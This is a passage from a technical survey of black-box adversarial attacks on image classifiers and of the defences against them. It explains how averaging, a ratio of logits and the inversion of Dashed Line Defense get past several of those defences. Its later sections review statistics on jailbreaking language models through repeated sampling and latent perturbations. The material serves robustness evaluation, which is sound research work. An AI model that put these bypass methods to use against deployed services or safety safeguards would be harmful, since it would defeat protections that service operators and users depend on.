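Byun and colleagues stress the smaller query budgets, where voting lowers the attack's success rate or leaves it about the same. At 200,000 queries, voting raises the success rate by half. By then, the attack without voting was gaining little from extra queries.

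### Does averaging have a limit?

Qin and colleagues argue that even unlimited averaging does little to overcome the defence. They prove an upper bound on the average squared length of the gradient during the attack. That average would shrink towards zero if the search converged, but as $M$ goes to infinity, the bound still contains a term of order $\nu^4d^3/\sigma^2$ times the step size.

If the bound stays large, this proof can't guarantee that the attack succeeds, but the attack may still succeed. The remaining term shrinks if the attacker takes more, smaller steps, and it seems to come from the proof rather than the defence. With perfect averaging, the attacker sees the averaged loss $F_\nu(x)=\mathbb{E}_v[L(x+\nu v)]$ without noise. This function is no steeper than $L$, so its finite differences satisfy the same bound as those of an undefended model, whatever the ratio of $\nu$ to $\sigma$.

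Byun and colleagues argue instead that the average answer need not equal the noiseless one, because neural networks are nonlinear. Their example is $F(x)=x^\top x$. At $x=0$ the true value is 0, but with noise of size $\nu$ in each of the $d$ input values, the average is $d\nu^2$, or about 15 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values and noise of 0.01. But this error is the same at every $x$, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from another. In a real network the error varies with $x$, so it need not cancel. Even then, the averaged loss is a reasonable target, because the attacker wants to fool the service as deployed, including its noise.

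They also found that as the attacker used more votes, noise changed the label of the attack's test points more often, up to 41% of the time. They take this as support for their argument, but it could equally mean that the attack was staying closer to the decision boundary, where noise changes about half the labels.

### A larger radius, and the price of more noise

The attacker can also enlarge the sampling radius. On a linear loss, raising $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.02 cuts the number of directions needed from 801 times the number without the noise to three times, with no repeated queries. Qin and colleagues confirm that small noise then offers little protection. On CIFAR-10, NES hardly ever failed when $\nu$ and $\sigma$ were both 0.01.

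A larger sampling radius makes the gradient estimate less accurate wherever the loss curves. On ImageNet, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of the bandit attack from 5.0% to 25.7%. Enlarging Square Attack's initial squares from 30% to 50% of the image doubled its average number of queries. The defender therefore wants noise larger than any radius the attacker can use without weakening the attack too much.

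More noise also causes more mistakes on ordinary images. To limit these, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on noisy images, which let them raise $\nu$ to 0.05. The next table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, against attackers who tuned both the radius and the number of repeats.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES failures | Bandit failures | Square failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
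| None | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuning, noise of 0.05 | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training, noise of 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

NES failed on 24.5% of images here, compared with 69–78% in the averaging test, which used the same noise and a radius of 0.001. The two tests used different networks, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of radius. An evaluation that leaves the radius at its usual value will overstate how well this defence works. Byun and colleagues considered a larger radius, argued that it would add its own error, and tested only averaging.

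If the noise is redrawn for each query, the attacker can also resubmit the same input until the model errs. A model that answers correctly 99% of the time on an input has only a 37% chance of answering correctly 100 times in a row. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) recommends fixing the random seed so that the same input always gets the same answer. In the paper's white-box tests, two of three randomised defences were about as robust with a fixed seed, while the third, DiffPure, dropped from 88% robust accuracy to 67%.

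A fixed seed would be a poor defence against finite differences. If the service adds the same vector $\nu v$ to every input, the attacker measures $L(x+\sigma u+\nu v)-L(x+\nu v)$, an ordinary finite difference at a slightly shifted point. The noise would have to differ between inputs but stay the same whenever an input is repeated. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against copying a classifier through its answers, makes its changes a deterministic function of the input, so repeating an exact query gives the attacker no new information. If such changes vary erratically from one input to the next, the attacker can still average the answers to copies that differ by one brightness level in a few pixels.

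### Random Logit Scaling

Noise on the input sometimes changes the label. *Random Logit Scaling* leaves the label alone and randomises only the confidence. For each query, the service

1. computes the logits $z$, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities;
2. draws a number $m$ uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10;
3. multiplies every logit by $m$ and returns the result.

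The ratio between any two class probabilities changes from $p_i/p_j$ to $(p_i/p_j)^m$. A positive $m$ never changes which class has the highest probability, but it can greatly change the margin. If two classes have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the service returns 0.55 and 0.45 when $m=0.5$, and 0.88 and 0.12 when $m=5$. When an attacker compares the answers for two nearby images, most of the difference comes from the change in $m$.

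These are success rates on ResNet-50 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries:

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 2.1% | 83.8% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0% | 57.8% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0% | 56.9% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

With the widest range, Square Attack's successes took an average of 14 queries, so nearly all of them came at the start. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, its success rate was 44.5% both after 1,000 queries and after 5,000. The paper takes such flat results as a sign of real robustness. But a search would also stop improving if one unusually small $m$ made the correct class's lead look tiny, because later proposals would rarely show a smaller lead.

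Tests with averaging support this second explanation. On CIFAR-10, with the widest scaling range, Square Attack succeeded on 36.3% of images with one query per point, 42.5% with ten and 75.7% with 25. Against input noise of 0.02, it succeeded on 57.0%, 74.2% and 94.9%. Random scaling is therefore harder to average away, but most of the images it seemed to protect were still vulnerable.

An attacker may not need to average at all. Given the scores of three classes, one answer is enough to cancel $m$:

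$$\frac{\log(p'_1/p'_2)}{\log(p'_1/p'_3)}=\frac{m(z_1-z_2)}{m(z_1-z_3)}=\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}.$$

If class 1 is the correct class and class 2 its closest rival, this ratio falls to zero exactly when the label is about to change, so an attacker can use it in place of the usual loss. The paper's threat model gives the attacker the scaled logits directly, but its adaptive test only tries averaging. A service that returns rounded probabilities would be safer, because a large $m$ turns them into ones and zeros, which reveal little more than the label.

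The distorted scores also affect honest users. On CIFAR-10, the widest range raised expected calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.027 to 0.045. The paper advises caution in applications that rely on confidence, such as medical ones.

### Answers that point the wrong way

Other defences change the scores by a fixed rule, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) describes the best known of these. Its linear version divides the correct class's lead over its closest rival into intervals of width $\tau$, and within each interval the reported lead falls as the true lead rises. With $\tau=6$, an attacker who lowers the true lead from 5 to 4 sees the reported lead rise from 1 to 2.

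An attacker who knows this looks for changes that raise the reported lead. A second version of the defence bends the slope like a sine wave, so that neither direction works everywhere. Fu and colleagues and *Random Logit Scaling* both broke it in 2026 by switching direction whenever the search stalls. In the *Random Logit Scaling* test on CIFAR-10, switching raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but it also raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946.

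Fu and colleagues propose Dashed Line Defense as a replacement. It cuts each interval into narrow strips and alternates between a rule with the correct slope and one with a reversed slope. With their settings, it reports a true lead of 2.0 as 3.2 and a true lead of 2.1 as 1.17. They tried four versions of Square Attack on a WideResNet, with 2,500 queries per image. Under the most damaging version, accuracy was 60.9% with Dashed Line Defense, 36.8% with the sine defence and 22.2% with the linear one.

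None of the four versions uses the formula itself. The correctly sloped rule always returns values from the upper 70% of an interval and the reversed rule from the lower 30%, so an attacker can tell from each answer which rule produced it and then solve for the true lead. In the first interval, $(3.2-1.8)/0.7$ gives 2.0 and $(1.8-1.17)/0.3$ gives 2.1. Anyone who knows the two settings can undo the defence without an extra query, so its protection depends on keeping them secret.

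### Gradient Confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* also returns misleading scores by a fixed procedure but tailors them to each input. For every query, the service

1. runs the model and computes how each logit changes with the input;
2. works out which slopes with respect to the logits would make the attacker's gradient point away from the true one;
3. searches for a probability vector near the true one whose slopes come as close as possible to these;
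4. rescales the vector so that its entries add up to 1, and restores the original top class if the search changed it.

To save time on ImageNet, the search adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities. The defence adds about 15% to the time per query.

Step 3 approximates the slopes by assuming that the returned logits change with the input in the same way as the model's own. But an attacker takes the difference between two returned values, and the service has solved a separate optimisation problem for each.

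The paper proves a lower bound on the probability of a wrong accept-or-reject decision, which input noise lacked. If $\theta$ is the angle between the true gradient and the one the attacker sees, random search errs with a probability of at least $\theta/\pi$, minus a correction for curvature that grows with the step size and the number of input values. Square Attack's proposals are large, so the correction could reduce the bound to zero.

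Along the path of Square Attack, the angle between the two gradients averaged 25 to 28 degrees on ten CIFAR-10 images, and many angles were near 50 degrees on ten ImageNet images. Ignoring the correction, this means wrong decisions about 15% of the time at the CIFAR-10 average and 28% of the time at 50 degrees. A direction 50 degrees off still has a cosine of 0.64 with the true gradient, which is far better than any estimate from a few random directions. The gradient estimation theorem predicts a benefit when the two gradients point in opposing directions, and these angles are much too small for that.

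Even so, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 99.4% to 30.7% with 1,000 queries, compared with 43.4% for the sine defence and 47.3% for random scaling. On a vision transformer, the sine defence did better, at 26.7% compared with 33.8%. Successful attacks on the ResNet-18 took 11 queries on average, so the search must have stalled on most other images. Sudden jumps in the returned scores could cause this as easily as a tilted gradient.

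The paper tested two adaptive attacks on the transformer, in which the attacker knows the defence and either averages over ten queries or switches direction. It reports the higher of the two success rates as the worst case: 30.1% for Gradient Confusion, 36.2% for random scaling and 40.5% for the sine defence. But the ordinary attack reached 33.8% against Gradient Confusion, so neither adaptive attack improved on it. Averaging could not have helped, because Gradient Confusion is deterministic and gives the same answer all ten times. A fairer test would use an attack designed for Gradient Confusion.

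This defence also makes the probabilities less reliable for users. The returned probability vector differed from the true one by an average of 0.58, summed over all classes, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for input noise of 0.01. The average exceeded the intended limit of 0.5 because the service rescales the vector after applying the limit.

### Attacks that ignore the scores, and detection

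Random scaling, Gradient Confusion and Dashed Line Defense all keep the predicted label, so every adversarial example for the original model still works on the defended one. The defences only make these examples harder to find using scores. None of them affects label-only attacks, so an attacker can switch to one. In Byun and colleagues' tests on an undefended ResNet-50, the label-only attack HopSkipJump succeeded on 88.4% of images within an $\ell_2$ distance of 5 after 10,000 queries. With the same limit and budget, the score-based Square Attack succeeded on only 12.3% of images against random scaling with the widest range. A developer who tests such a defended model only with score-based attacks will greatly overestimate its robustness.

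Input noise interferes with label-only attacks, but attackers can respond by sending more queries. Detection systems make those queries riskier by storing past queries and looking for series of near-identical images, which ordinary users rarely send. Repeating the exact same image to average out the noise is the easiest pattern to spot, so noise and detection work well together.

Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread queries over a long period, which forces the service to keep and search a long history. Detection can also miss attacks that use very few queries, such as the label-only attacks mentioned earlier, which Blacklight missed.

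## How far the result of a sampled attack can be trusted

Several of the defences above looked strong until someone tried a different attack. On a deterministic model, a successful attack proves a weakness, because anyone can submit the changed input and get the same wrong answer. A failed attack is harder to interpret. The neighbourhood may contain no adversarial example, or the attack may have missed one because it sampled too little, drew unlucky directions or followed a misleading loss.

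### True and measured adversarial risk

Uesato and colleagues define the true adversarial risk of a model as its average loss at the worst point of each neighbourhood:

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x,\epsilon)}\ell(x',y)\Big].$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $R$ is one minus the true robust accuracy. Finding the maximum is usually infeasible for a large network, so evaluators use the point $a(x)$ that some attack returns and measure

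$$\hat R=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(a(x),y)\big].$$

No attack can do better than the worst point, so $\hat R$ is never larger than $R$. Uesato and colleagues call the gap $R-\hat R$ the model's obscurity to that attack. Ordinary test error has no such bias and gets closer to the true error as the test set grows. Testing an attack on more images makes $\hat R$ more precise but does not change the obscurity.

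Nobody can compute the obscurity directly, but a second attack gives a lower bound on it. If accuracy is 75% under the first attack and 10% under the second, the obscurity to the first attack is at least 65 percentage points. It may be larger, because a stronger attack could reduce accuracy below 10%.

### Defences that only hid their gradients

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to look for such gaps, with up to 1.6 million queries per image.

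One target was PixelDefend, which cleans each image before classification by moving its pixels towards values that are likely under a generative model. Gradients vanish when backpropagated through this long procedure, so in their strongest test PixelDefend's designers used adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier. In a replication on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$, accuracy under that test was 75%. SPSA, which needs only the outputs of the whole system, cut accuracy to under 10%. Every query had to run the cleaning procedure, which limited Uesato and colleagues to 100 images. But even 10 correct answers out of 100 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 17% for accuracy under this attack, well below 75%.

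JPEG compression also blocks gradients because it rounds values. On ImageNet with $\epsilon=2/255$, a model with JPEG compression had 15% accuracy against transferred examples and 0% against SPSA.

Some weak evaluations can be exposed without sampling. A denoising network that won a 2017 defence competition kept 75% accuracy against transferred examples, but its designers had tested it with the wrong attack. The system was differentiable, so ordinary projected gradient ascent through the denoiser and classifier together reduced its accuracy to 0%.

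### When sampling and exact gradients agree

The same comparison came out differently for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 47% under projected gradient ascent and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where gradient ascent had failed on only two of 1,000 images. If the exact gradients had been misleading, sampling at a finite distance should have found many more of these images. Uesato and colleagues took this as support, though far from conclusive, for the view that gradient ascent is a near-optimal attack on such models.

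Agreement between SPSA and gradient ascent is decent evidence against hidden gradients, but it can't rule out a problem with the loss they share. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Its strongest model kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under gradient ascent, and the two attacks reached similar losses on most images. A third attack, which tried each wrong class as a target in turn, lowered accuracy to 56.3%. SPSA and gradient ascent had both used the untargeted margin loss, so they could fail on the same images for the same reason.

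### AutoAttack and the standard evaluation in 2026

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argued that many evaluations failed because researchers had to tune the attack for every new defence. Their test suite, AutoAttack, has fixed settings and combines four attacks:

- projected gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss, with an automatic step size;
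- the same method aimed at nine target classes in turn, with a new loss;
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The new loss addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. When a model gives nearly all the probability to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. On one CIFAR-10 model this happened to almost every gradient entry, and gradient ascent achieved little. Dividing all the logits by a constant changes no label, yet it was enough to make the attack much stronger. The untargeted form of the new loss avoids the problem by dividing one difference of logits by another:

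$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Any common multiplier cancels. On a correctly classified image, this is the ratio that also undoes Random Logit Scaling, with its sign reversed.

Square Attack is the only one of the four attacks that doesn't use gradients, so it can still work when gradients mislead the other three. The automatic step size did worse than fixed steps mainly on models with masked gradients, where a very large step of $2\epsilon$ worked best. Square Attack also makes large changes, which suit those models.

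Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

It was still the standard in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool currently used by RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it on 1,024 validation images per model. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard's $\ell_\infty$ list, the newest from 2024.

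Designers may tailor their defences to pass a fixed test, so *RobustBench* also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's checks suggest that it has overestimated robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robustness figures remain sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. AutoAttack runs Square Attack only once, so the result on a borderline image can depend on the random seed.

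### Success as a probability

For one input and fixed settings, a randomised attack has some probability $p$ of success, taken over its random seeds. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $r$ runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^r .$$

Suppose an attack succeeds on 50% of images in a single run, and let $p$ be the probability that one run succeeds on a given image. At one extreme, every image has $p=0.5$, and at least one of five independent runs succeeds on about $1-0.5^5$, or 97%, of the images. At the other, half the images have $p=1$ and half have $p=0$, and five runs still succeed on only 50%. The first model has almost no robustness to an attacker who tries repeatedly, although a single run gives the same success rate for both.

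Putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on what restarts can achieve. The more $p$ varies between images, the less restarts help.

Comparing overall success rates across a few seeds can't distinguish an attack that has a 50% chance of succeeding on each image from one that always succeeds on the same half of the images. With 1,000 images, the standard deviation of the overall rate between seeds is only 1.6 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second. A developer who sees 49%, 51% and 50% may conclude that the attack is reliable, even though half the images change their outcome from one run to the next. Recording the result for each image reveals this in two runs.

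Even if all $n$ runs fail on an image, each run may still have had some chance $p$ of succeeding. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence of $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large.

| Runs without a success | Upper limit on $p$ | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
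| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Five failures are weak evidence. If $p$ were really 45%, ten more runs would succeed more than 99% of the time.

A developer can check a whole test set with fewer queries by running the attack once more, with a new seed, on each image that survived all the earlier runs. The fraction of these attacks that succeed is an unbiased estimate of the survivors' average $p$. If none of 500 succeeds, that average is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, though a few images could still have a much higher $p$.

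These limits apply only to the attack that produced them. On the MNIST model described earlier, each image that withstood 10,000 restarts of projected gradient ascent probably had a $p$ below 0.03% under that attack, yet the search over linear regions found adversarial examples for most of them.

With a fixed amount of computation, more restarts also mean shorter runs, which may all stop before the attack has had time to work. In the 2019 paper by Uesato and colleagues, 20 restarts of 200 steps did slightly better than 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, with one twenty-fifth as many steps in total.

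### How reports go wrong

As shown earlier, a comparison can mislead if queries are averaged only over successes, which penalises an attack for solving harder images, or if the budgets are unequal, as in the batch-size experiment.

Reporting only the best run overstates an attack's success rate. With 100 images that all have $p=0.5$, the success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of five runs is about 6 points above the average, so a paper that compares its own best run with a single run of another attack can report a 6-point gain even if the two attacks are identical. It is legitimate to count an image as broken if any of the five runs succeeds, because a real attacker can also run the attack five times, but the query count must then include all five runs.

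### When the model's outputs are random too

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A single output therefore gives a poor estimate of the risk, as does a single run of the attack, because both results depend on chance.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured the difference on 100 harmful requests. They counted a request as a success if a judge model rated any sampled answer harmful. The last column below shows the success rate that fifty outputs would give if every request had the same chance of success. This calculation assumes that the single outputs came from the same distribution as the fifty.

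| Model | One output | Fifty outputs | Fifty, if all requests were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | over 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | over 99% |
| Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defence | 2% | 11% | 64% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" version | 4% | 52% | 87% |

The measured rates are well below those in the last column, so some requests must be much harder than others. The rate for fifty outputs has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the rate for one.

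Gemma also went from looking safer than Llama 3.1 with one output to looking less safe with fifty. With only 100 requests, the 8-point gap at fifty outputs could be chance, so the more cautious conclusion is that Gemma's advantage disappeared.

Judge errors can inflate results when an attack is scored over many outputs. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, fifty harmless answers have a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Beyer and colleagues chose a judge designed for few false positives and checked a subset of its ratings against human labels. Repeated sampling can also inflate results, because some requests succeed without any attack. On Llama 3.1, fifty outputs without an attack succeeded on 46% of requests, and 1,000 outputs on 65%. Evaluators who report 79% under attack should report the 46% next to it.

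Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, included this kind of control. Their test, MASTER, rewords a maths question up to 15 times without changing its meaning and stops when the model gets it wrong. As the control, they asked the original question the same number of times. They used only questions that the model had first answered correctly. The last column shows how often the models were right when asked the successful rewordings five more times.

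| Model and test set | Failed under repetition | Failed under rewording | Accuracy on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 68.0% | 94.0% | 47.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 78.1% | 88.6% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, GSM8K | 39.3% | 61.7% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, MATH-500 | 42.0% | 62.7% | 46.5% |

Repetition alone produced 64% to 88% as many failures as rewording did. Hou and colleagues conclude that rewording is the main cause of the failures, but the comparison is not quite fair. They repeated the questions at temperature 0.6, which makes answers vary, while the rewording figures come from the main experiment at temperature 0. Repetition at temperature 0 would produce almost no failures, because a model should give the same answer every time. But any change of wording can change the answer, even at temperature 0, so a better control would reword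 the questions without using the model's earlier answers.

The retests are also weaker evidence against the models than Hou and colleagues suggest. They describe the failures as reproducible, yet the models answered correctly in about half of the retest attempts. MASTER had selected each rewording because it failed once, and some of those failures were due to chance. Measuring how much harm the rewording did would also require the models' accuracy on the original questions at temperature 0.6.

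### How much results vary between seeds

Recent papers on language models have begun to report results for several seeds. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), random disturbances inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct led it to answer harmful requests. At the most vulnerable of its 32 layers, the success rates for three seeds were 42%, 56% and 65%. Gu and colleagues describe this variability as not substantial. But if each of the 100 requests varied independently, the standard deviation across seeds would be at most about 5 points. It was 12, so the seed must have affected many requests at once.

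The choice of random seed can change how large an improvement appears. A gradient-based version reached 82%, which was 41 points above the random version in the main experiment, but the gain would have been only 17 points against the best of the random version's three seeds.

A second measure counted a request as a success if a disturbance at any layer worked. The success rate varied little between seeds, at 92%, 98% and 96%, because most requests are almost certain to succeed at least once in 32 tries. Fixing the seed did not guarantee the same result, since the seed that gave 92% in the stability test gave 96% in the main experiment.

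*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reported 96% success from a single run on Llama-2-13b-chat, with 100 attempts for each of 100 requests. Five more runs with different seeds averaged 98.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Chance alone would produce about that much spread at a success rate so close to 100%. All five runs used the same trained attack model, so the spread doesn't include variation from training.

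The high figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. The success rate was 5% with one attempt per request, 73% with 25 and 96% with 100. If every request had $p=0.05$, the formula would give 72% after 25 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates are close to these, so the chance of success per attempt was fairly similar across requests, unlike in the tests by Beyer and colleagues.

With only 100 requests, modest differences between methods are hard to establish. On GPT-4o, the main method succeeded on 45% of requests (95% confidence interval 36% to 55%) and a control on 32% (24% to 42%). Treating the two results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Both methods were tested on the same requests, so a paired test, which compares the outcomes request by request, could give a clearer answer.

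### A reporting protocol

A developer who wants others to be able to interpret a sampled attack can report the following:

1. **The setting.** State the neighbourhood, the loss, the attacker's access and the query cap, along with the sampling radius, the samples per step and the step length. Say whether the attack tests points outside the neighbourhood.
2. **Repeated runs.** Attack every input with at least five seeds. Give the average success rate of a single run, its spread, and the share of inputs on which any run succeeded. Publish the number of successes for each input.
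3. **All the queries.** Plot success against total queries, including failed runs, restarts and repeated measurements. Give every attack in a comparison the same budget and the same effort at tuning.
4. **The survivors.** State how many runs each surviving input withstood and the upper limit on $p$ that follows. Attack the survivors once more with new seeds and report how many fall.
5. **A different kind of attack.** Run exact gradients where they exist, a random search with large steps, and an attack designed for the particular defence. Use more than one loss. Count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it.
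6. **Random outputs.** Report results for one output and for many, and keep the attack's seeds separate from the model's. Retest each success on new outputs. Run plain repetition with the same number of outputs at the same temperature, and estimate how often the judge is wrong.
7. **Uncertainty.** Give confidence intervals that reflect the number of inputs, and use paired tests when two attacks face the same inputs.
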